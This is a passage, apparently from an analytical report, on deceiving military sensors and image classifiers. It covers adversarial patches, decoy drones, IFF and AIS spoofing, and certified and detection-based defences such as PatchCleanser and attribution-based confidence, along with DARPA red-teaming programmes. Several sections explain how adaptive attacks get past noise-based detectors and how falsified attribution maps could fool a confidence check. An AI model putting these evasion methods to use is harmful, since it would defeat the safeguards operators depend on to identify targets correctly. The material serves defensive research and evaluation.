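All the trials with printed patterns on vehicles tested whether a detector would find the vehicle. Du and colleagues' patterns lower the detector's confidence that any vehicle is present, and a missed vehicle gets no label, friendly or hostile. The trials therefore provide no success rate for making a camera label an enemy vehicle as friendly.

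Lennon and colleagues' simulation is closer to that problem because its patches were designed to produce a chosen label, and it suggests that the choice of label greatly affects success. They tried 15 everyday labels, such as "mailbox". When they designed the patches for every rotation, the five easiest labels averaged 81 per cent success and the five hardest averaged 2 per cent. An enemy who needs one particular friendly label can't switch to an easier one. However, the simulation used a general image classifier, so it doesn't show whether military labels would be among the easy ones.

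Detectors can also mislabel a vehicle when an attack isn't working. In the desert trial, one model labelled the Jeep a haul truck and, in a close-up frame, a building. The pattern on the Jeep's roof had no apparent effect in either case. An army whose detector confuses vehicle types this easily has an identification problem even without an attack.

Hartnett and colleagues argue that an optimised pattern is worth using only if it works at least as well as ordinary camouflage or decoys, but they did not make that comparison. An army testing its own detector could usefully film the same vehicle from the heights and angles its drones use, first with an optimised pattern, then with an unoptimised one of equal size, and then with a plain camouflage net. To test imitation as well, it would need to record which label the detector gave the vehicle each time, and include a vehicle with ordinary friendly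 markings painted on its roof.

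## What has happened in war and at sea

The wartime record gives few success rates for deception because, unlike in a research trial, often only the deceiver knows what each vehicle really is, and both sides have reasons to misreport what happened. The record does show which kinds of deception armies find worthwhile. But it overrepresents those that leave evidence, such as a decoy's wreckage or malware on a hacked tablet, compared with those that leave none, such as an enemy truck that passed as friendly and returned to its own side.

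### Hacked tablets and an artillery app

The clearest case of compromised devices involves the Android tablets that Ukrainian soldiers use to plan and carry out missions. In 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that hackers controlled by Russian military intelligence had used tablets captured on the battlefield to try to enter the armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. The SBU found nearly ten samples of malware and said it had blocked the attempt. Ukrainska Pravda (2023), citing CNN, reported that it was unclear how successful the attack had been.

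NCSC's *Infamous Chisel* (2023), a joint analysis by agencies in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, describes Android malware that ran in place of a standard system program. It copied files from military and ordinary apps, collected GPS data, searched the local network for other devices about every two days and let the hackers log in remotely. The agencies rated the malware's sophistication low to medium. The hackers made little effort to hide it, perhaps because many Android devices have no software to detect it.

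The tablets support Kott's rule that designers should assume the enemy gets in, but they are not a case of spoofing. The SBU said the samples were built to extract information, and the functions the agencies list are for collecting data and keeping access. The nearest thing to falsification is a component that could have misdirected a device's network lookups. Hackers who can log in to a tablet might also be able to change what its user sees, but a false marker on a map could expose an intrusion that gives them true information every day. Attestation is meant to reveal changes such as the replacement of a system program.

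An earlier claim about an infected app is much weaker. In December 2016 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to Russian military intelligence had hidden malware in an Android app. A Ukrainian artillery officer had written the app to help crews fire D-30 howitzers faster, according to SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike said the hack had contributed to heavy howitzer losses, citing figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. VOA then reported that CrowdStrike had misrepresented the institute's data, and the company revised its report in March 2017, according to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017).

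The app's maker called the report "delusional". A technical adviser to Ukraine's military told VOA that an infection was theoretically possible but that someone would have spotted it, and that none of the hundreds of gunners he knew had mentioned D-30 losses caused by hacking. *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*, a summary by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, records that the Ukrainian army also denied the report. Even according to that summary, separatist units had to use drones to find the guns' exact positions. An infected copy of the app may well have existed, but there is little evidence that it caused Ukraine to lose any guns. If it did, the malware helped the enemy locate the guns and did not change any label.

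### True replies to the wrong side

The declassified history of IFF is also mostly about stealing information. During the Second World War, many British bomber crews left their IFF sets switched on over Germany because they believed the signals interfered with searchlights. R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence, recalled in *Most Secret War* (1978) how hard it was to talk them out of this. German operators learned to trigger the sets and track the bombers by their replies.

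The British later did the same to German night fighters. *Confound and Destroy* (Streetly, 1978), a history of the Royal Air Force's electronic warfare group, describes Perfectos, a device that triggered the fighters' IFF and gave a British crew their direction and distance. A German crew could escape it by switching off its IFF, but then German guns might take the fighter for a British aircraft. Over North Vietnam, American fighters carried Combat Tree, equipment that read the replies of MiG transponders. According to *Clashes* (Michel, 1997), it let crews identify MiGs before they could see them.

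In all three cases the reply was true, and it let the side that triggered it correctly label as "foe" an aircraft that might otherwise have been unknown. The deception was of the transponder, which replied to an enemy's interrogation signal as if a friend had sent it. Later systems encrypted the interrogation signal as well as the reply. Well-documented cases of an aircraft passing as friendly by sending the enemy's own reply are hard to find. Secrecy may explain some of this, because a force that had managed it would want to do it again.

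In a simpler case of false identity, Russian engineers fitted some drones flown over Ukraine with Ukrainian SIM cards to make them harder to jam, according to *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation from November 2024. The mobile network would treat such a drone as a local subscriber, so a foe would pass as a neutral. This is the closest real case to the rogue device in the earlier table of threats, but it deceives only the phone network, and radar would still show an incoming drone.

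People can also give a false identity by voice. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a fake radio call that Maurin made from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. Not knowing who held a trench, Maurin pretended to be calling for help from inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, come out of a bunker and search the trench. The call had made Russian soldiers look for an enemy who wasn't there, and their reaction showed who held the position. The only source for this is Maurin, who later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

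### Warships in two places

Most large civilian ships and many warships broadcast their name, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and websites collect the messages. Nothing in an ordinary AIS message proves who sent it. In *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, published by the monitoring organisation Global Fishing Watch, Bergman (2021) started from a few tracks known to be false and searched for others with the same unusual features. The search found false tracks for around a hundred warships, including American, Russian and European ones.

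Satellite images and webcams have shown that several AIS tracks of warships were false. In September 2020, AIS data placed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and its escorts on a course for the Irish Sea, but a satellite image of the position showed no ships, as Harris (2021) reported in WIRED's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones*. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Public webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa all night, according to Sutton (2021) in *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base*.

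The false data kept each ship's real identity but showed the ship somewhere its presence would look like a provocation. The tracking websites' software accepted the positions, although a webcam was enough to expose one of the tracks as false. There is no public evidence that any navy acted on the positions, and nobody has established who created them. The Black Sea track was at least plausible, because HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea a few days later, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. A military network that borrowed civilian AIS data would take in such tracks along with the genuine ones.

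### Decoys over Ukraine

Most of the attacks in the laboratory and field studies would help a dangerous object escape attention. Russia's decoy drones are instead cheap, mostly harmless objects meant to look armed. A person familiar with Russia's drone production told the Associated Press that in late 2022 Russia came up with a plan to launch armed Shahed drones among dozens of decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam.

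The main decoy drones are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar pulses back towards their source, so that a small drone returns an echo like a Shahed's. UNITED24 Media reported on the lens after Ukrainian specialists took a Parodiya apart. Because specialists can examine the wreckage, these decoys are the best-documented case of signature imitation in the war. Their share of attacks has varied.

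| Period | Decoys as a share of drones (%) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | More than 50 | The person familiar with Russian production and a Ukrainian electronics expert |
| October to December 2025 | 38–42 | Monthly official Ukrainian figures |
| Night of 5–6 December 2025 | 54 | 653 drones, of which about 300 were armed |
| Some small attacks, late 2025 | 20 | Official Ukrainian figures |
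| Planned production for 2026 | 45 | About 50,000 decoys and 60,000 armed drones |

The figures for late 2025 come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), and the production plan comes from Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. In October 2025, Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, also put the decoys' share at about 40 per cent (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*).

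These shares need some caution because, a year earlier, Ihnat had told the Associated Press that each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude, and that the air force had no way of identifying it in flight. Either identification has improved since then, or the air force estimates the shares from wreckage and other evidence after an attack.

The decoys work even though the defenders know about them, because even with radar they can't rule out that a particular decoy is armed. A Ukrainian sharpshooter who had shot down perhaps a dozen drones told the Associated Press that crews learn what a drone carried only after it falls.

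What this costs the defender depends on the weapon they use. Suppose an interceptor costs *C* and always hits, an armed drone would do damage worth *M*, and *p* is the probability that an approaching drone is armed. Firing is worthwhile when

*pM* > *C*.

If 60 per cent of drones are armed, firing at every drone is worthwhile only when the damage an armed one would do is at least 1.67 times the cost of the interceptor. That threshold is $5 million for a $3 million missile and about $4,200 for a Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone, which costs $2,500 by Maurin's figures, so a crew with enough Stings should fire at everything. Frontliner puts the price of a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and that of a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. The attacker therefore comes out far ahead when a Western missile is used on a decoy and roughly breaks even when a Sting is. Decoys still use up the defender's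 stock, since stopping 100 armed drones takes 167 interceptors when 40 per cent of the targets are decoys.

A better sensor would not entirely solve the problem, because some decoys are dangerous. Ihnat said the Gerbera can carry explosives. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *WAR & SANCTIONS* (2025) describes a newer decoy and reconnaissance drone that can carry a warhead of up to 15 kilograms. Other decoys carry cameras that reveal where the air defences are. If crews learned to ignore anything that looked like a Gerbera, Russia could arm more of them.

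It is difficult to say how much the decoys have helped Russia. Anokhin found that large attacks had lower hit rates than smaller ones, although one might expect the opposite if the decoys worked by overwhelming the defences. In some large attacks only about 5 per cent of all drones hit a target, while in attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day the rate could reach 40 to 50 per cent. The comparison isn't a fair test, because many large attacks went deep into Ukraine and the most successful strikes tended to be near the front or the border. Large attacks also usually included missiles, and one purpose of the drones was to exhaust the defences so that more missiles got through, a benefit that drone hit rates don't measure.

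Hit rates also rose during 2025, from about 3 per cent of all launches in January to 17 per cent in December. Anokhin attributes the rise to shorter routes, antennas that resist jamming, live cameras and the constant large number of drones. He considers the number of drones the most important factor. Decoys add to that number, but nobody has separated their contribution from the rest.

The older decoys may also be losing their value. By May 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, and Russia then turned to jet-powered ones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, counted around 350 jet launches in June and 1,500 in July. By November, jets made up to 95 per cent of the drones on some days, according to Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026). A slow foam drone should be easy to tell from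 a jet by speed alone, whatever lens it carries, so the shares from 2025 may be a poor guide to the attacks of late 2026.

Russia began fitting real R-60 air-to-air missiles to some Shahed attack drones in late 2025, and later added mock-ups to others. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, said the mock-ups were meant to intimidate aircrews and draw interceptors. Defenders who see a mock-up still correctly identify the drone as hostile, but may overestimate the danger it poses to the aircraft chasing it.

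Ukraine also uses decoys, including fake air defence systems. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Some of the Russian strikes may have hit decoys, but the officials may also have exaggerated, or counted a single launcher as a system.

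None of these cases shows a decoy fooling a trained classifier. Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake. The analyst Samuel Bendett, quoted by CEPA, a US think tank, thinks machine learning could eventually distinguish decoys from armed drones by size, engine sound and flight pattern. If so, decoys would work best before the enemy had collected examples of them.

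### Mistakes without a deceiver

Armed forces often misidentify objects when nobody is trying to fool them. The first three cases in the table come from official inquiries: the US Navy's Fogarty report (1988), the US General Accounting Office's review of an air force investigation (1997) and a British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry (2004). The fourth comes from Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

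| Case | Error | Who or what made it | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air flight 655, Persian Gulf, 1988; 290 killed | Neutral taken for foe | The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes | They believed the climbing airliner was descending, and linked it to a military identification code |
| Two US Black Hawk helicopters, northern Iraq, 1994; 26 killed | Friend taken for foe | Two US fighter pilots, by eye | No valid IFF reply; the pilots mistook the helicopters for an Iraqi type |
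| British Tornado jet, near the Kuwaiti border, 2003; 2 killed | Friend taken for foe | A Patriot system's software, then its crew | No working IFF reply; the software classed the jet as a missile |
| School in Minab, Iran, 2026; about 120 children killed | Neutral taken for foe | Unclear | Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI |

The Vincennes's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew misread or misreported it. In the Patriot case, the software gave the wrong label and the crew had very little time to question it. In 1994 and 2003, a missing or invalid reply helped lead to unidentified aircraft being classified as hostile.

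The causes of the Minab strike are less certain. Those in the table come from US officials cited in the press, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir, whose Maven targeting system US forces used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. None of the reported causes involves deception, but an outdated record of a building's use can produce the same false label as a spoofed one.

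Such accidents make deception hard to prove. Suppose a network mislabels 2 per cent of friendly objects by accident, and an enemy successfully spoofs one friendly object in a thousand. The enemy would then have caused only about one in 21 of the false labels. To prove spoofing, an investigator would need evidence beyond the error itself, such as captured equipment, a recording of the raw measurements or an admission. A missile may have destroyed the equipment, and a network that passes on only labels will not have kept the raw measurements. The enemy has good reason not to admit the deception, while an army that has shot down its own aircraft might prefer to blame the enemy.

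### What the law allows

The law of armed conflict permits much of this. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) allows ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys and misinformation as examples, so imitating a Shahed's echo is lawful in itself. The Protocol bars states that have joined it from using the enemy's flags, emblems, insignia or uniforms during an attack, or to shield or assist military operations, so their tank crews may not attack under the other side's painted markings. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and its Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* interprets the older rule against misusing enemy emblems as covering visible objects but not codes and passwords. On that reading, a false IFF reply could be lawful where a false flag on the same vehicle would not be. At sea, custom allows a warship to fly a false flag until it attacks. The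 strictest rule prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by inviting their trust in a legal protection and then betraying it. Fighters commit perfidy if they pose as civilians to get close enough to attack, or if they attack from a vehicle marked with a red cross. The Protocol defines perfidy by what an adversary is led to believe, and lawyers have not settled whether deceiving only a piece of software, such as by making it label a tank "neutral", meets that definition.

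## Tests of classifiers built to resist deception

The law permits most of these deceptions, so armies have to expect them. Comparing different sensors and filtering false updates out of shared training help, but each classifier should also be hard to fool on its own. Researchers have tried training classifiers on examples altered by attacks, cleaning the input, rejecting suspicious images, and proving that no patch up to a certain size can change the classifier's output.

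### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while it is learning and train it to give the right label anyway. They look for the model *f* that minimises

E[max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)],

where *L* measures the model's error when the true label is *y*, the maximum covers every change *δ* the attacker could make, and E is the average over the training images.

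An attacker can lower the score of the linear classifier from the laboratory attacks by *ε* times the total size of its weights, so training against the attack pushes the model to rely on fewer inputs. If it learns to ignore 8,000 of its 10,000 inputs, the attack can lower the score by 0.4 instead of 2. But the ignored inputs also carried some evidence. If losing them lowers the score of an unaltered enemy vehicle from 1 to 0.6, the model's confidence in "foe" falls from 73 to 65 per cent without an attack. Under attack, it is 55 per cent instead of 27.

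*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) lists this loss of accuracy on clean data as one weakness. Developers also need to know how the attacker will alter the examples, and some attacks still succeed. A model trained to resist faint changes across a whole image may have little protection against a bold pattern on a roof. In the test on paired visible and infrared images described earlier, the attack still worked about half the time after adversarial training.

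### Cleaning the input and rejecting suspect images

A defender can also blur, compress or reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. In the same visible-infrared test, this cleaning helped even less than adversarial training. Blurring can remove a fine pattern, but it also removes details that distinguish one vehicle from another, and a car photographed from high above shows few of these to begin with. Blurring would probably not remove a pattern made of large blocks of colour.

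Some detectors compare an image with a cleaned copy and reject it if the two differ too much. According to Bhusal and colleagues, two well-known detectors of this kind, Feature Squeezing and MagNet, worked on small images but not on larger ones such as those in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

The PASA detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's output and attributions change. An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to the result. PASA sets its thresholds from clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks. On average, its AUROC beat that of earlier detectors of the same type by 14 per cent on small colour pictures and 35 per cent on ImageNet. The attacks in these tests made small changes to stored images.

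Bhusal and colleagues also argue that with simple pictures of digits, noise changes the model's output more for attacked images than for clean ones, while with more complex photographs it changes the output more for clean images. A detector that always treated a large change as suspicious would then reject clean photographs, which is a reason to calibrate it on the images it will actually receive.

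### Why the tester must know the defence

A low attack success rate can mean that a defence is strong, or only that nobody has designed an attack against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives the example of a detector that checks a model's confidence and its stability under noise. The detector could recognise images from two standard attacks. The first produced images that the model classified with abnormally high confidence, and the second produced images so close to the boundary between two labels that a little noise changed the result. Making the first attack more resistant to noise helped, but its success rate stayed low because the confidence was still abnormal.

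An attacker who knew how the detector worked would aim for an image with ordinary confidence and stability, which none of these attacks tried to produce. Bhusal and colleagues report that other researchers got past a noise-based detector by mimicking clean images in this way. That detector also needed more than 2,000 noisy copies of each image, which would be far too slow for a small sensor.

In a fair test, the attacker knows the defence's design and thresholds, as an enemy with a captured device might. Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against an informed attacker. They found that the attack took more computing and that PASA's performance was still "competitive", although a detector can be competitive with others and still miss many attacks.

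### A guarantee against small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no patch within stated limits can change the label, whatever the attacker knows. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes one that works with any image classifier. This defence covers parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

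The paper's example uses a strip of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. Five masks, each two pixels wide, are enough to cover every possible position of the patch. Suppose the strip shows a tank and the attacker has put a patch on pixels 1 and 2. The model labels the strip once with each mask.

| Pixels hidden | Is the whole patch hidden? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Yes | Tank |
| 2–3 | No | Truck |
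| 3–4 | No | Truck |
| 4–5 | No | Bus |
| 5–6 | No | Truck |

A simple majority vote would return "truck". PatchCleanser instead checks each minority label by keeping the mask that produced it and adding each mask in turn as a second one. Hiding pixels 1–2 covers the patch, so the model outputs "tank" all five times and PatchCleanser accepts that label. With pixels 4–5 hidden, the model may output "bus" for most of the second masks, but it outputs "tank" when the second mask hides pixels 1–2. The labels disagree, so PatchCleanser discards "bus". If no minority label passed this check, it would return the majority label.

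The proof requires the model to label the unpatched strip correctly under every combination of one or two masks, which is 15 combinations here. If it does, the attacker can't force a wrong final label. At least one label in the first round will be right, because one mask hides the patch. A wrong minority label will fail the second round, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and produce the right label. A wrong majority label can't be chosen by default, because the right label would then be in the minority and would pass the second round.

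PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 per cent of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for the best earlier certified defences. It could guarantee the correct label for 62.1 per cent of the images against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, still treated it as the best certified defence for images with a single label.

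These guarantees apply to test images whose true labels are known. They estimate how often the defence will hold, but an operator can't use them to determine whether a particular image in the field is protected. *MRCert* (2026) describes its method as the first masking defence that can certify the recovered label of a patched image after deployment.

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers patches only up to 2 per cent of the image. The roof patterns in the 2021 outdoor trial measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, roughly 12 per cent of the area of a car seen from above, which is six times that limit if the car fills the image. Larger masks could cover the pattern but would hide more of the car, and a mask that covered camouflage painted over the whole vehicle would hide the vehicle too. PatchCleanser also only classifies images, so it doesn't help if a detector has already missed the vehicle.

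### When the mask hides the evidence

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser could certify almost no pictures of German traffic signs. The signs differ mainly in a small symbol at the centre, which one mask can hide. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images when used with an ordinary small network.

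They then trained their models on images with two of the defence's own masks applied, often over the centre. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The patches covered 2.4 per cent of the image.

| Model and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
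| Small network, masked images | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

The defence made results under attack slightly worse with ordinary training, because the models often misread the masked images, but improved them with the new training. The patches were optimised against the undefended models and inserted digitally at random places, so an attacker who knew the defence could do more damage. The certified figure for ResNet-50 means that its accuracy on these images would still be at least 60 per cent.

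The defence causes many more errors on clean images, so a sensor that rarely encounters patches may make fewer mistakes without it. ResNet-50 with ordinary training and no defence misclassified 0.8 per cent of clean images, compared with 6.3 per cent with masked training and the defence. If all errors are equally bad, the defended version is better only when more than 38 per cent of images carry a patch like those in the test. If an attack always fooled the undefended model and reduced the defended one to its guaranteed accuracy of 60 per cent, the break-even share would be about 8 per cent.

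Friendly and enemy vehicles may look as alike as two speed limit signs with different numbers. If both sides drive the same exported vehicle and can be told apart only by a painted marking, a mask over the marking hides that difference. Training the classifier can then help only if the vehicles differ in other ways it can learn.

Computing time is another drawback. Saxena and colleagues used 36 masks, so the model runs 36 times per image when all the labels agree and 666 times in the worst case. On a small processor that takes 20 milliseconds per run, each image would take between 0.7 and 13 seconds. Using fewer masks saves time, but the masks must be larger. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, covering a 32-pixel patch on an image 224 pixels wide takes either 36 masks that each hide 8 per cent of the image or nine that each hide 18 per cent. *PatchCURE* (2023) looks for better compromises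 between computing time, accuracy and guaranteed protection.

Some defenses guarantee only that they will detect a patch, without recovering the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes one such method, whose certified accuracy was only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below its clean accuracy on three image datasets. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can then force the model to raise an alarm every time and give no label. That may be enough to let an enemy vehicle get close.

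### Checking what a prediction rests on

The IoBT research alliance supported a different check, which tests whether a label survives when the features behind it change. Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, presented it in 2019. Their method first calculates the attribution *Aⱼ* of each input *xⱼ*, such as a pixel. It then makes many altered copies of the image by resetting some inputs to a baseline value, for example black. It selects input *j* with probability

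|*Aⱼ*/*xⱼ*| / Σₖ |*Aₖ*/*xₖ*|,

so it mostly changes the inputs to which the model is most sensitive. In a linear classifier with a black baseline, *Aⱼ* is *wⱼxⱼ* and the ratio *Aⱼ*/*xⱼ* is simply the weight *wⱼ*. The attribution-based confidence (ABC) is the share of copies that keep the original label. If 92 of 100 copies of a tank picture still come out as "tank", the confidence is 0.92.

This should work well against a patch. A patch covers a small area but has to influence the classifier more than the rest of the image does, so resetting a few of its pixels may be enough to bring back the true label. According to a poster on the project, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System Attribution Based Confidence ABC for Deep Learning*, masking 0.4 per cent of the attributions changed nearly 80 per cent of the labels on patched images. Jha and colleagues also tested two kinds of patch on 1,000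 ImageNet pictures, along with four attacks that change pixels across the image, and found low confidence for most of the attacked images.

The method needs only the finished model, so an army can use it on a model bought without the training data. It should be less useful against camouflage that spreads its effect over the whole vehicle, or against a good decoy. A model that labels an inflatable tank as a tank because of its turret and gun is relying on the same features it uses to recognize real tanks, so the label may be just as stable.

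Jha and colleagues also took a model trained on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing and letters, which it had never seen. About 70 per cent of the digits had a confidence above 0.85, compared with 19 per cent of the clothing pictures and 26 per cent of the letters. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore reject about 30 per cent of the digits and still accept about a fifth to a quarter of the unfamiliar images. If friendly vehicles behaved like the digits, the network would treat about three in ten as doubtful. A lower threshold would reject fewer friendly vehicles but accept more unfamiliar objects.

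No published attack appears to have been designed specifically against ABC, and Jha and colleagues did not try one. They acknowledged that attributions can be manipulated, but argued that fooling a model and its confidence measure together is harder than fooling the model alone. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) had already shown that an attacker can do something similar, by generating images that produced both a randomly chosen false label and a randomly chosen false attribution map, with little loss of success in fooling the classifier. If a false map pointed ABC towards unimportant pixels, ABC would reset those pixels, the wrong label would remain, and the confidence would be high. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would work.

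*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that when a safety monitor uses ABC, the confidence value is a cautious estimate only if the attributions are accurate, which a developer would have to justify separately. The monitor would probably also need a second guard to check that the system is in surroundings it was designed for.

### Showing the explanation to an operator

An army could also show the attribution map to the operator who has to act on the label. An operator who saw that the label "friendly truck" was based on a painted square on the vehicle's roof rather than its shape might look again. But the 2018 attack could also produce a reassuring map for a disguised vehicle. The study suggested that this is possible because such maps describe only part of how a model reaches its result.

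Jha and colleagues tested software without human participants, so their experiments don't show whether a map helps people catch wrong labels. As the Vincennes case showed, giving people the right information is not enough. A useful trial would give operators a mixture of right and wrong labels, with and without maps, and include some maps falsified by an attacker. It would have to count the correct labels that operators rejected as well as the wrong ones they caught, since a map that made people doubt every label would also lead them to catch more errors.

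### Noticing that a model is out of date

A classifier can also become unreliable if the enemy introduces something new, as Russia did when it moved from foam decoys to jet-powered drones. One sign would be a rise in the share of low-confidence results. Suppose 30 per cent of ordinary objects score below the threshold, as with the digits, and 81 per cent of new decoys do, as with the clothing. If the decoys make up a fifth of the objects detected, the share of low scores rises from 30 to about 40 per cent.

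A single low score is weak evidence, so a standard method is to keep a running total. Each low score adds ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, and each normal score subtracts ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.15, but the total never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a level *h*. False alarms are on average at least e^*h* reports apart, and the system needs roughly *h*/0.0226 reports to detect the decoys.

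| Average gap between false alarms, at least | Reports needed to notice the decoys, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 600 |

At a road where sensors see 100 vehicles a day, the lowest setting would detect the decoys in three days but could give one false alarm every ten days. A network with 1,000 such roads could have 100 false alarms a day. The highest setting would reduce the network's false alarms to about one every ten days but would take six days to detect the decoys. Pooling reports from several roads where the same decoys appear would shorten the delay.

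Fog, a dirty lens or a change of season can set off this kind of alarm just as a new decoy can. The alarm also fails if the model gives a decoy the wrong label with high confidence. In that case the army needs to compare past labels with what the objects turned out to be, for instance by examining wreckage. An enemy might also set off the alarm on purpose so that the army retrains its model on examples the enemy has prepared.

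### Official tests in the United States

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Much of its published output consists of tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed where researchers can repeatedly test a defence against known attacks and change the scenario. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that GARD developed further but did not create. ExecutiveGov (2021) also lists APRICOT, a public set of images of physical patches, and reports that the programme aimed to help researchers avoid common mistakes in evaluating their defences. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported in March that DARPA had handed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief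 Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Testing against known attacks makes defences easier to compare, but someone who knows how each defence works still has to attack it.

The successor programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a team to do this to whole military systems. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". In March 2025, SABER's manager told potential contractors that no Defense Department organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using such teams (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). The department's existing guidebook had phases for cybersecurity tests but no equivalent for AI.

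Bastian planned two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. Attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle in the first exercise and to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions in the second. They may combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the model. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), they also have to consider several sensors at once. They will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so the results could show how much an attacker gains from knowing more. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

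SABER scores its attackers by

*R* = 1/(*θ*₁*P* + *θ*₂*T* + *θ*₃*C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to 1. If a vehicle normally averages 10 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 6, *P* is 0.6. With equal weights and *T* and *C* also at 0.6, *R* is 1.67. If the team then halves its time and cost, *R* rises to 2.5, an increase of 50 per cent, although the vehicle is no slower than before. The programme's goal for the final experiment is an increase of 40 per cent, so anyone reading the eventual scores will need to see *P* separately. The main measures are also speed and mission success, which don't show how often an attack made a system label a foe as a friend.

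No results from the exercises appear to be public as of late 2026, probably because the work is at an early stage. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

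## Tests of ways to find compromised and false devices

Networks usually protect classifiers' labels with digital signatures. A signature proves which key signed a message, but not that the message is true.

Authentication checks that a device holds a valid key, so it works mainly against outsiders. A captured sensor already belongs to the network and may still hold its key. An army can look for captured sensors by checking their software, watching their behaviour or scoring how often their reports turn out to be right. It then has to decide whether to remove any it finds.

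### What authentication leaves open

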